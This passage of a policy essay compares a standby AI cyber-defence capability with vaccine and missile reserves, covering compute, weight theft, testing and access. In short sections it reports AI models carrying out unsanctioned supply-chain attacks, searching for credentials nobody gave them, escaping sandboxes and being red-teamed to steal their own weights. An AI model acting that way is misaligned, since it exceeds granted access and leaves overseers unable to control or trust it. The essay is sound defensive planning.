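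The British agreement also ties the country to one company and one platform. If the next pandemic virus needs a protein vaccine, the Harwell plant will be of little use. The EU's reserve covers three kinds of vaccine and is more likely to include the right one, but its plants may have less practice at making pandemic vaccines. A government that could afford both arrangements would be better protected than one that spent twice as much on either.

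### Multiyear orders for interceptors

A missile factory has no routine civilian market, so the government has to keep it in work by ordering missiles. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to do this on a very large scale through "framework agreements", in which it tells companies how much it expects to buy over periods of up to seven years. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* lists the main targets. Lockheed Martin is to raise yearly output of PAC-3 MSE interceptors from about 600 to 2,000 by 2030. Output of THAAD, a larger interceptor for ballistic missiles, is to rise from 96 to 400 a year. Another manufacturer, RTX, plans to make more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles a year.

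The companies take the first part of the risk, because they have to build factories before most of the orders arrive. Lockheed Martin has committed more than $9 billion, and L3Harris has committed more than $1 billion to a rocket motor site in Virginia. Listed companies with framework agreements spent 31 percent more on plant and equipment in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, although some of that went to their civilian businesses.

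However, a framework agreement provides no money. Congress has to appropriate it, and the Pentagon has to sign a contract. Some of this has happened. For 2026, Congress allowed multiyear contracts for eight types of missile, and over the summer the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $58.6 billion for PAC-3, up to $35 billion for THAAD and $22.9 billion for Tomahawk.

The next year's orders are less secure. The Pentagon requested 3,203 PAC-3 interceptors for the 2027 budget year, but 2,936 of them (92 percent) depended on a reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority. Congress had not passed it when CSIS published its analysis in late summer. Without the bill, the request falls to 267 interceptors, fewer than the 341 requested for 2026 and less than half a year's output at the current rate. In early December the government was still running on a stopgap law that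 restricts increases in production.

The orders will not help much in the war that prompted them. PAC-3, THAAD and Tomahawk missiles take between 25 and 51 months to manufacture, so one ordered in August 2026 would arrive between September 2028 and November 2030. If PAC-3 output rises evenly to the target over four years while wartime demand stays at 2,000 a year, the shortfall would average 700 a year. Covering it for four years would take a stock of 2,800 interceptors, but the United States has been drawing down its stocks to fight Iran.

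The harder problem will come once the United States has refilled its stocks. It may then need far fewer than 2,000 interceptors a year, which would leave the rest of the new capacity idle. A seven-year agreement postpones this until about 2033. If orders then collapse as they did after the Cold War, companies will close lines and suppliers will leave, much as they did with the Stinger. The Pentagon could avoid this by deciding now what minimum production rate it will pay for after the stocks are full.

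Long orders can also tie the government to the wrong weapon. The army wants interceptors that cost less than $1 million each, and Lockheed Martin has announced one that it expects to cost less than half as much as the PAC-3 MSE. If the cheaper models work, the government may regret some of its PAC-3 orders. Simpler weapons might also reduce the need for idle capacity, since companies could make more of them after a war begins. Anduril signed an agreement in May 2026 and expects to deliver its first 1,000 surface-launched Barracuda-500M missiles in 2027, whereas a Tomahawk takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. But the government doesn't yet know how well many of these cheap weapons work, and giving up the proven line before it does would repeat the mistake the army made when it stopped buying Stingers.

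### Allied orders

Sales to allies can use part of the idle capacity. The production targets in the framework agreements include missiles for other countries, so the Pentagon does not intend to buy the full output. But foreign orders have to be regular, or the line will shut down between them, as the Stinger line did.

Allied orders also create a conflict in wartime. Suppose a line makes 2,000 interceptors a year, of which the United States buys 1,200 and its allies 800. If the United States suddenly wants all 2,000, it must delay its allies' deliveries, and the allies may be under attack from the same enemy. The line is warm, but not all of its capacity is spare. Buyers will trust such an arrangement more if the contract specifies in advance who gets which deliveries in an emergency, as EU FAB does by giving the EU priority.

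### How support fades after a crisis

Cuts to research funding are an early sign of fading interest, because a government can make them without closing a factory. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) tracks spending on tests, treatments and vaccines for the diseases most likely to cause a pandemic. In the 2024 financial year, funding fell by 18 percent for COVID-19 and 29 percent for the other diseases.

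Part of this was a normal decline after a pandemic. COVID-19 still received $1.5 billion, far more than any other disease on the list. One of the largest falls, for the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya, came partly from a change in who answered the survey. But funding for platforms that could be used against many diseases rose by 21 percent, or $150 million, and a planner worried about an unknown virus would want to fund those platforms.

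The reliance on US government money is more worrying. The US government was the largest funder for all but three of the diseases, and among the top three for the rest. It was also the largest funder of platforms for tests, treatments and vaccines, so a single change in US policy could undo most of the progress.

In August 2025, the US agency BARDA cancelled 22 mRNA projects, including one for an inhaled powder vaccine. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that the government should support other kinds of vaccine instead. The government valued the cuts at $500 million, but the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat thinks this was probably the most that the contracts could have paid, so the actual loss of funding was likely smaller. The United States also ended a programme for better COVID-19 vaccines and closed a group of centres searching for antiviral drugs.

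BioNTech's closures and the American cancellations both weakened mRNA technology. BioNTech had lost its customers, while BARDA had changed its mind about what to support. Governments and companies do not have to keep paying for a platform they no longer believe in, and a good alternative could make up for the loss. But mRNA had the best record of speed in 2020, and research teams are hard to reassemble once they break up. Other governments could not easily take over the projects because so much of the world's funding came from one country. Within a year, CEPI was appealing for money during the Bundibugyo epidemic.

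Funding also tends to follow the last outbreak. Spending on mpox fell sharply in 2023 and recovered in 2024 as the disease spread again. H5N1 bird flu, which had infected American poultry and dairy cattle and some people, received just $50 million in 2024, about as much as the world spent on SARS and MERS before COVID-19. Long contracts with staggered end dates would offer some protection, because no single budget could cancel them all.

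### When finished stock is the better purchase

For mpox, buying vaccine in advance makes more sense than paying to keep a factory on standby. The virus is known, a licensed vaccine exists and outbreaks keep occurring, so health workers could use stored doses as soon as they found a case. Reserved capacity would be too slow, because an outbreak could spread widely during the 12 months that some EU FAB contractors have to deliver.

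In October 2025 the European Commission signed a larger contract with the Danish company Bavarian Nordic. Pharmaceutical Tech's *Bavarian Nordic Awarded Expanded European Commission Procurement Framework* (2025) reports that the contract replaces a 2022 arrangement and allows the purchase of up to 8 million doses over four years. At two doses each, this would cover 4 million people, less than 1 percent of the EU's population. But mpox spreads mostly through close contact, so health services can concentrate on patients' contacts and others at high risk. The vaccine also protects against smallpox.

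The contract gives governments an option to buy, and only the doses they order become a stockpile. A country that orders only after an outbreak begins may have to wait behind other customers. Ordering some vaccine every year gives a country doses on hand and helps keep the manufacturer's production line ready for use.

A stock of this kind can still hold the wrong vaccine if a related virus causes the next outbreak, as happened with Ervebo in the Bundibugyo epidemic.

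## What a standby AI capability consists of

A stored AI model does nothing until someone runs it and connects it to whatever it has to defend, so most of a standby AI capability consists of things other than the model.

Cyber defence is one example. Suppose attackers break into hundreds of hospitals and power companies in the same week. The government normally lets AI only assist human security staff, but it has arranged to activate thousands of agents in an emergency. An agent is a running copy of a model that works on a task with tools, such as a program for running code. The agents would search for intruders and find and fix the weaknesses that let them in.

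The table lists the parts that such a system needs. The comparison with vaccines and missiles is the author's own reasoning.

| Part | How to hold it in normal times | Closest precedent | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Store them | A finished missile | Copies cost almost nothing, and a thief can take one without removing the original |
| Inference compute | Keep it busy with other work, with a right to take it over | Reserved capacity in a vaccine plant | A data centre can change tasks within hours |
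| Software that runs and coordinates the agents | Keep it running on a small scale | The tools and recipes of a warm line | An update can change it overnight |
| Connections and permissions | Set them up and test them, then switch them off | Trial protocols and agreements on sharing samples | An attacker may be able to use the same connections |
| Safety testing | Do the general tests early and the rest on the day | A vaccine platform's safety record | Results may not carry over to the next model |
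| Trained operators | Keep them practising | Missile assembly workers | One person may have to supervise hundreds of agents |
| Staff who act on the results | Keep them employed and available | Contact tracers and vaccinators | The agents could do some of this work themselves |

Some work has to wait until an attack happens. Until defenders know how the attackers got in, they cannot write the agents' instructions for that attack, choose which networks to protect first or test a particular repair. This work is the equivalent of the antigen in a vaccine, and it may be a small share of the total.

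### Copying the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the weights of a trillion-parameter model at about 500 gigabytes in a compressed format. That fits on a portable drive and would take about seven minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

Unlike a vaccine or munitions manufacturer, the owner of one set of AI model weights can run as many copies as the available computers allow. Every missile, by contrast, needs its own motor and seeker. Storing extra copies of the weights does not enlarge the defence, and output does not have to climb slowly as it does in a factory. The scarce inputs are computing power and access to the defended systems.

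Many agents can share one copy of the model. In Epoch AI's calculation, a rack of 72 linked chips reads the weights from memory once to produce the next token, a fragment of text, for every user it is serving. Adding users therefore raises total output until the chips reach their limit on arithmetic. A rack reaches that limit at about 870 simultaneous users if requests are 8,000 tokens long, but at only 130 if they are 25,000 tokens long. Agents that carry a long record of their earlier work therefore need much more hardware than the same number of people asking short questions.

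### A burst of 10,000 agents

In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the work in unusual detail. The company heard a rumour on 1 September that other researchers had solved two problems of this kind. Its agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first of them started, so the work must have begun within about a day of the rumour.

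The agents worked in groups and exchanged messages within them. Nearly 100 of them first solved a related problem in about 50 hours, which persuaded the staff to move agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. The staff also used a coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. So people still made some of the main decisions, though they could not follow the work in detail. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, more than eight a second.

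They also produced about 130 billion tokens, an average of roughly 410,000 a second. By a rough calculation from Epoch AI's estimates, one modern rack could produce about 400,000 tokens a second from a trillion-parameter model if requests were short. With requests of 128,000 tokens, which are more like the work of agents, the same output would take about 40 racks, or 2,800 chips. That is less than 0.1 percent of the 3.4 million chips of this generation that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. OpenAI's model may need much more computing power per token, but even ten times as many chips would be less than 1 percent of the total.

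Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work alone would cost $6.5 million, about as much as 14 Stinger missiles. Running at the same rate for a month would cost about $53 million, which is a small sum for a national emergency.

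OpenAI could start so quickly because everything it needed was already in use. It had the chips, the coordinating software and staff with the authority to redirect them, and it was still training the model. This was like switching a hot production line from one product to another. A government that had only stored the weights would first have had to assemble the chips, software and staff.

The problem also suited a quick start. The agents worked in isolation with a saved copy of the internet, so nobody had to give them access to a hospital's servers. Once they had a proof, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to convert it into a form that a computer could check. Defenders have no equivalent way to check that a repair to a live network won't break something else. The run is good evidence that a prepared owner can start 10,000 agents within about a day, but it provides almost no evidence about access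 or the safety of the results.

### Finding computers at short notice

The world has plenty of computing power for a burst of this size. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. Ten thousand agents would need at most 0.1 percent of that hardware.

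Most of that hardware will be busy, though. In May Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. Its demand figures are highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models in use are. If the figures are roughly right, an emergency user will rarely find thousands of idle chips and will usually have to take over chips that paying customers are using.

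Capacity has since grown faster than estimated in May. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026), Li finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Raw computing capacity understates the change because running a model also depends on memory and the connections between chips.

At this rate of growth, a reserve of chips that starts at 1 percent of the world's capacity to run agents will be about 0.2 percent a year later if its owner adds nothing to it. Better software and more efficient models would let the old chips do more than before, but their owner would still fall behind attackers who rent newer machines. A right to a share of a provider's current fleet loses less relative capacity over time than a fixed set of chips. Vaccine plants have less of this problem because a steel tank does not lose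 most of its relative capacity in a year.

The owner also has to decide whose data centres to use. Epoch AI notes that the leading AI companies do not use much of the world's AI computing power, so a reserve does not have to take machines from the company that made the model. But running a secret model in another company's data centre means sending the weights there, where they could also be stolen.

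A contract for reserved compute should probably specify how many agents the system can run at once, as well as how many chips it has. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, has a benchmark that replays the work of real coding agents to measure how many a system can run at once, per megawatt, at an acceptable speed. A similar test on security work would let the buyer check a data centre's claimed capacity in normal times, much like asking a missile factory to run at its surge rate for a week.

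### Access, operators and repairs

An agent can repair a hospital's server only if the hospital has given it a connection, an account and permission to make changes. Arranging this may take an afternoon for one hospital, but could take weeks for hundreds of organisations during an attack, because each has its own lawyers, equipment and rules about patient data. For a similar reason, scientists working on Bundibugyo had to wait for samples.

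The owner can set up the connections in advance and leave them off, but without upkeep they may stop working within months as staff replace servers and passwords expire. Each connection also gives an attacker a possible way in. Letting each hospital control when its connection is turned on partly solves this, but the hospital then has to find someone to turn it on during an attack.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described a similar obstacle in defence. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, they wrote that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defence needs, which they blamed mainly on missing computing infrastructure and slow policy and procurement. The obstacles they name lie outside the model itself, though their account is a year old and their laboratory could gain from the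 investment they recommend.

Some tentative evidence suggests that private infrastructure is the hardest part for a government to reach. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) listed actions a government might need to take in an AI crisis and judged whether it could take each in time. They thought most would not be possible in time without preparation, and they rated those involving private AI infrastructure as less available than others. They were more optimistic about cyberattacks than about AI systems escaping human control, because existing institutions could handle some of the response to a cyberattack. The team had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and says it does not hold the findings strongly.

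The operators need practice with the actual system. If 50 people supervise 10,000 agents, each is responsible for 200, too many for one person to read everything they do. Operators would have to rely on monitoring software and know when to distrust it. Raytheon could call retired workers back to build Stingers because the missile had hardly changed, but a retired AI operator might return to a system with a different model, tools and ways of failing.

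Somebody must then act on what the agents find. Suppose the agents examine 500 networks overnight and find four serious weaknesses in each. If the organisations' staff can check and repair a combined 100 weaknesses a day, the work will take 20 days. Doubling the number of agents would not shorten it, just as producing Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine faster would not have brought its efficacy trial forward.

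Attackers can also use the delay before a fix reaches users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which a freely available model built working attacks on the Firefox browser from fixes that users had not yet received.

Letting the agents make the repairs themselves would remove most of the queue. It would also require the widest permissions and the most testing, because a mistaken repair could spread to hundreds of hospitals before anyone noticed. An owner could let the agents take reversible steps on their own, such as disconnecting a suspicious computer, and require a person's approval for the rest. Even disconnecting a computer needs care, since it may be running a patient's monitor.

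### How quickly a stored model ages

The best recent evidence on ageing comes from attack tests. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models did on the British government institute's hardest simulated company network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, summarises the results:

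| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An owner who had stored GPT-5.6 Sol would have had a model that always failed a task its successors always completed. According to the AI Security Institute, as recently as April the first model to get all the way through an easier simulated network had done so in only three of ten attempts.

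The conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute turned off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But the institute had not planted a way in, and its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states that the network's design had passed a security review.

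A jump from no successes to complete success also exaggerates the difference between models, because an attack that fails at the last step counts the same as one that fails at the first. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, used challenges of varying difficulty on real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent with GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17 to 39 percent. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. The newer model was clearly better, but the older one could still do some useful work.

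Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of security tasks the best models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Length is measured by how long a task would take a human expert. At that rate, the best models would handle tasks about six times as long after a year. The institute has since found newer models ahead of the trend.

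Unlike a vaccine, a stored model does not decay, but it becomes obsolete as attackers get better models. Missiles also become obsolete as enemy aircraft improve, though this usually takes years. The army could store Stingers for 17 years and still find them worth sending to Ukraine.

The most useful measure of shelf life may be how long the stored model stays ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months on security tasks, and the institute has since found a narrower gap. If the gap were six months, a model stored for longer than that would have no lead over the open-weight models available to an attacker. The institute warns that open-weight models may not match the most recent advances as quickly, so the gap could widen again.

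All these tests measure how well a model attacks. A defender knows the network, can read its software and does not have to hide, so an older model might protect a system better than these results suggest. But the older model could still miss weaknesses that an attacker's newer model would find.

### Testing a product that keeps changing

A safety record may carry over much less between AI models, even those from the same company, than between vaccines on one platform. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on, so this behaviour would be alarming in a system with access to hundreds of hospitals. An owner who assumed that the new model would behave as well as the older one they had tested could have made the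 defence more dangerous by upgrading.

Safeguards complicate the tests. OpenAI tested its safeguards more and strengthened its security controls because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Safeguards meant for the public might also block defenders, since looking for weaknesses can resemble preparing an attack. A government may therefore want a version with fewer safeguards. It would have to test that version separately, because the public version's record would be weak evidence of how it behaves.

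Software can also change during an operation. During the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI moved its agents to a version of the model with more training as soon as one was available. That was safe enough for mathematics, because a faulty proof would fail the computer's check. Switching models during an operation in a hospital network would be more like changing a vaccine's formula halfway through a vaccination campaign.

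The owner can freeze the system, which then becomes outdated, or update it and repeat the tests. Suppose a better model appears every four months and testing takes six weeks. An owner who deploys each model once it passes will be using one that is between six weeks and five and a half months old. If testing took four months, the model would be between four and eight months old. Faster testing therefore extends the useful life of the defence, which buying more chips does not do. Keeping the previous version available gives the owner a fallback if the new one fails.

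Even when the weights are frozen, a change to the agents' instructions, their tools or the hospital's software can alter what the agents do. The tests also go out of date. The UK institute spent five months building its hardest network, and the new models defeated it the first time the institute tested them. Once every candidate passes, a test cannot show which is best, so the owner has to keep paying for harder ones.

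### Theft of the stored model

The owner of stolen model weights, unlike the owner of a stolen missile, still has the original and may not notice the theft. The thief can make as many copies as its computers allow. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to build superintelligent AI, warns that capable states may be able to steal weights despite strict security.

Keeping the model switched off does not prevent theft, and may make it more harmful, because defenders would not be using the model when attackers start to. Limited access to chips would not stop a thief either. The median successful run in the UK test cost $168, so someone with a stolen model could attack one company cheaply.

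A government would like copies at several sites in case one data centre fails or comes under attack, but each extra site adds to the risk of theft. If each site had a 1 percent chance of a theft in any year, and the risks were independent, 20 sites would have an 18 percent chance of at least one. Two or three well-guarded copies are probably better than 20, since a new one takes minutes to make. Missile stocks, by contrast, are better spread out, because that makes it harder to lose them all at once.

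### Proposals for holding AI in reserve

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons do not address how to keep an AI system ready but switched off. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys writers who compare AI competition with arms races, consider whether threats to data centres could deter a rival, or treat advanced chips as the equivalent of the uranium and plutonium used in bombs.

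Generous and colleagues come closer to describing a standby AI capability when they discuss deterrence. They worry that AI will help an enemy defeat existing American weapons, and suggest readying a wide range of alternatives, including some that the United States has already developed but chose not to deploy. This would be a hedge against AI, but the reserve would consist of weapons. They acknowledge that readying them could set off a destabilising arms race.

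Nuclear latency is a closer comparison, though it is also an analogy. A latent nuclear state has the materials and expertise to build a bomb quickly but has chosen not to. It gets some of the security of a weapon without most of the danger and expense, and the owner of a standby AI system hopes to do the same. In both cases, restraint is useful only if the owner can act before the threat has done its damage.

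The analogy fails because the last step is harder to see with a stored model than with a bomb. A country that decides to build a bomb usually needs weeks or months of work, and inspectors may detect some of it. Activating a stored model could take hours and would look much like ordinary computing from outside the data centre. Rivals would therefore have little reason to believe that the system was off. They would also have little reason to believe that it was only for defence, because a model that can find weaknesses in its owner's networks can find them in theirs. The owner could let inspectors see what its computers are running, but the inspectors might also learn which networks the model defends and how.

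## Readiness investments for a standby AI capability

The value of a readiness investment depends on which delay it removes and how long the other delays are. The time budget below uses invented figures and continues the example of an attack on hundreds of hospitals and power companies. It assumes that the defender already has a stored model and that each stage starts when the previous one ends.

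| Stage | Without preparation | With preparation | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to activate | 7 days | 6 hours | Written rules and timed drills |
| Obtain computers | 7 days | 6 hours | Compute on call |
| Test the system's safety | 14 days | 12 hours | Tests finished beforehand |
| Connect to the networks | 21 days | 12 hours | Connections and permissions set up beforehand |
| Start the software and train operators | 10 days | 12 hours | Routine work in a limited mode |
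| Search the networks and write repairs | 1 day | 1 day | None |
| Install the repairs | 30 days | 30 days | None yet |
| Total | 90 days | 33 days | |

Preparation cuts the first six stages from 60 days to 3, so the total falls from 90 days to 33. Installing the repairs takes the other 30 days. Cutting the first six stages further, to one day, would save only two days, while cutting installation time by a third would save ten. Neglecting one stage can also undo much of the gain, since a defender who prepared everything except the connections would need 53.5 days.

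The total runs to the last repair. Many networks would be safe earlier, especially if defenders started with the most important ones.

### Project Glasswing, the nearest real case

In April 2026 Anthropic considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking to release. It gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists launch partners including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, as well as more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

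Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project on 7 April. Most probably started quickly because they had skilled security teams and were searching their own code. Organisations more like the hospitals in the example came later. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, that about 150 more organisations would join, including some in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

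The partners very quickly found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update of 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the restricted model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, but that its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain. Spending on the search had risen sharply at the same time, and Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in usage credits. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the clearest practical gain was fewer false alarms, which saves human reviewers time.

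Repairs were much slower, at least where outsiders can count them. Anthropic also searched for flaws in open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The table shows how many of the flaws reported to maintainers had been fixed.

| Count | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May, serious flaws | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| 22 May, all flaws | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
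| 2 November, public ledger | 5,087 | 217 | 4% |
| 30 November, separate tally | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The second row comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, the third from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and the last from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The two November counts differ, as did earlier ones. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found 421 repairs on Anthropic's dashboard and 202 in its ledger. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, so the higher figure is probably more accurate. Even by that figure, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

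VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 repairs with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings and calls the result a staggering failure. That comparison is too harsh, because most of the findings were unchecked suggestions from a model. Outside reviewers had examined only 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, and maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported. The figures do show a second backlog, because human reviewers could not keep up with the model either.

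The public counts also leave out much of the project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that they exclude the repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. Some evidence suggests these repairs are faster. Anthropic's commercial security tool, which used a less capable public model, helped customers fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to companies repairing their own code. A standby system is therefore likely to work best if the people who receive its findings can also make the repairs.

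### Compute on call

The simplest reserve of computing power is a set of idle chips, but it is also the most wasteful. Suppose 10,000 agents need 2,800 chips, as in the rough calculation for OpenAI's mathematics run, and that a chip rents for $3 an hour. Leaving the chips idle all year would cost about $74 million, or $736 million if the agents needed ten times as many. When demand exceeds supply, idle chips also delay other people's work.

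An interruptible contract avoids most of this cost. Cloud companies sell spare machines at a discount on the condition that they can take them back at short notice. Amazon gives customers two minutes' warning, and Google usually gives 30 seconds. A government could pay a provider to rent out enough machines on these terms and to clear them when the government needs them. If this right cost 10 percent of the rent, the reserve of 2,800 chips would cost about $7 million a year. Customers who accept interruptions mostly run jobs that can stop and resume, so taking the machines back should not shut down services such as a hospital's booking system.

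The closest precedent is EU FAB, whose vaccine plants do other work until the EU needs them. The risk in this arrangement is overbooking. If several governments and companies have reserved the same machines, they could all need them at once in a widespread attack, much as several missile programmes depend on the same supply of rocket motors. The contract should set the order of priority.

Credits are a poor substitute for reserved capacity. After the Glasswing credits ran out, Anthropic planned to charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At the output price, $100 million would buy up to 800 billion tokens, about six times what OpenAI's agents produced on the Navier–Stokes problem. But credits do not ensure that any chips will be available when needed.

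Without a contract, the US government could try placing a priority-rated order under the Defense Production Act, which covers services as well as goods. The rules normally give a supplier 10 to 15 working days to accept or reject a rated order, though an emergency order can require an answer within hours. The provider might also dispute which customers it has to disconnect. A rating would therefore work better as a backup to a contract that already settles these details.

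Governments can also cut off access to a model. After the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, Anthropic announced that a US export-control directive required it to suspend all access to both. It was offering a newer Mythos model by October, but a hospital under attack could not have waited that long. Defenders who rely on a model hosted abroad need to get export permission in advance and keep a second model available.

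### Safety tests finished before the emergency

Anthropic's preparation of Mythos Preview shows how much testing fits into a day. The company previously gave staff access to a new model as soon as it had passed checks during training. This time it kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen kinds of test. The tests included replaying a week of real requests from staff and having security specialists try to get the model to steal its own weights. The team found no sign of consistent harmful goals and approved the model for internal use.

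Anthropic acknowledges that the test missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only later, when staff used the model under monitoring. It gives several reasons, including that very long tasks are hard to simulate and that few people were involved. The 24-hour limit also encouraged testers to look for the most obvious failures. Anthropic plans to keep the test but rehearse it on earlier versions of each model.

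Detecting rare failures requires very large tests. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses. If a standby system failed in this way once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks would have only a 10 percent chance of revealing the problem, and testers would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95 percent chance. At that rate, 10,000 agents doing 100 tasks each in the emergency would fail about 100 times.

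The long tests have to be done before an attack, so that the 12 hours in the time budget are left for checks that depend on the attack. The precedent for this early testing is the safety record of a vaccine platform. A team of 20 specialists at $500,000 each per year would cost $10 million a year, plus computing.

The owner must also repeat the tests for each model. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between April and November, so an owner staying current would have needed four rounds of tests in about seven months. Upgrades can improve safety or harm it. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the latest version was better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of closed test environments. GPT-6 Astra had shown the opposite change.

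### Connections and permissions set up in advance

In the invented time budget, setting up connections in advance saves the most time, about 20 days, and it needs little new technology. Each organisation signs an agreement on data and liability, creates accounts for the agents and decides what they may read or change. Its own staff test the connection regularly and control when it is on.

Incomplete permissions can make an AI system less safe as well as slower. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was most likely to try to get around restrictions when it lacked the access it needed for a task, or when an outage or bug blocked it. It sometimes searched for credentials that nobody had given it. These situations are likely to be common in an emergency if defenders set up accounts in a hurry. Agents should therefore have the access their task requires and a simple way to report when they are blocked.

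Most of the cost is staff time. If 500 organisations each spent 20 working days a year on readiness, at $800 a day, the total would be $8 million a year. The delays in sharing samples during the Bundibugyo outbreak are a reason to spend this money early.

### Routine work and timed drills

Doing a little useful work every week keeps a standby system's software up to date and its operators in practice. The system could make the owner's software safer by checking code for flaws before release, as many Glasswing partners now do with Mythos Preview. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 agents would cost about $53 million a month at public prices, so running 100 of them would cost about $530,000 a month, or $6.4 million a year.

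The work has to be useful to the people who receive it. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that sends open-source projects reports that no person has checked. VulnCheck looked at 34 published reports to curl and found that the maintainers had decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor ones, and not yet ruled on nine. If operators send out many weak reports in normal times, recipients may ignore the important ones in an emergency.

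Small-scale work also does little to prepare staff for a large operation, as Emergent learned at its vaccine plant. Drills have to provide that preparation, and the AI Cyber Challenge shows how much they can matter. DARPA, the US military's research agency, and a government health research agency ran this competition from 2023 to 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The final lasted about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for using AI models.

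Before the final, the organisers spent three months testing their own equipment, then held three unscored rounds with increasing budgets and numbers of tasks, as Zhang, Park and colleagues describe in *SoK* (2026). The teams could not touch their systems during these rounds, just as in the final. Both organisers and teams found faults that would otherwise have caused failures in the final.

A drill for a standby system could start with an unannounced call to the official who authorises its use. It would be timed from that call until several hospitals had installed a harmless test repair, because timing it only until the agents started would leave out the slowest stages. The agents could work on copies of the networks so that mistakes did no harm. One day at full scale would cost about $1.8 million in computing, so four such days a year would cost about $7 million.

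### Bounded tools as the bridge

In the invented budget, even a well-prepared system takes three days to produce its first repairs, so defenders need something to use in the meantime. Bounded tool AI can serve as the bridging stock. Security staff would use it to sort alarms, search code and draft repairs, and would approve each change themselves.

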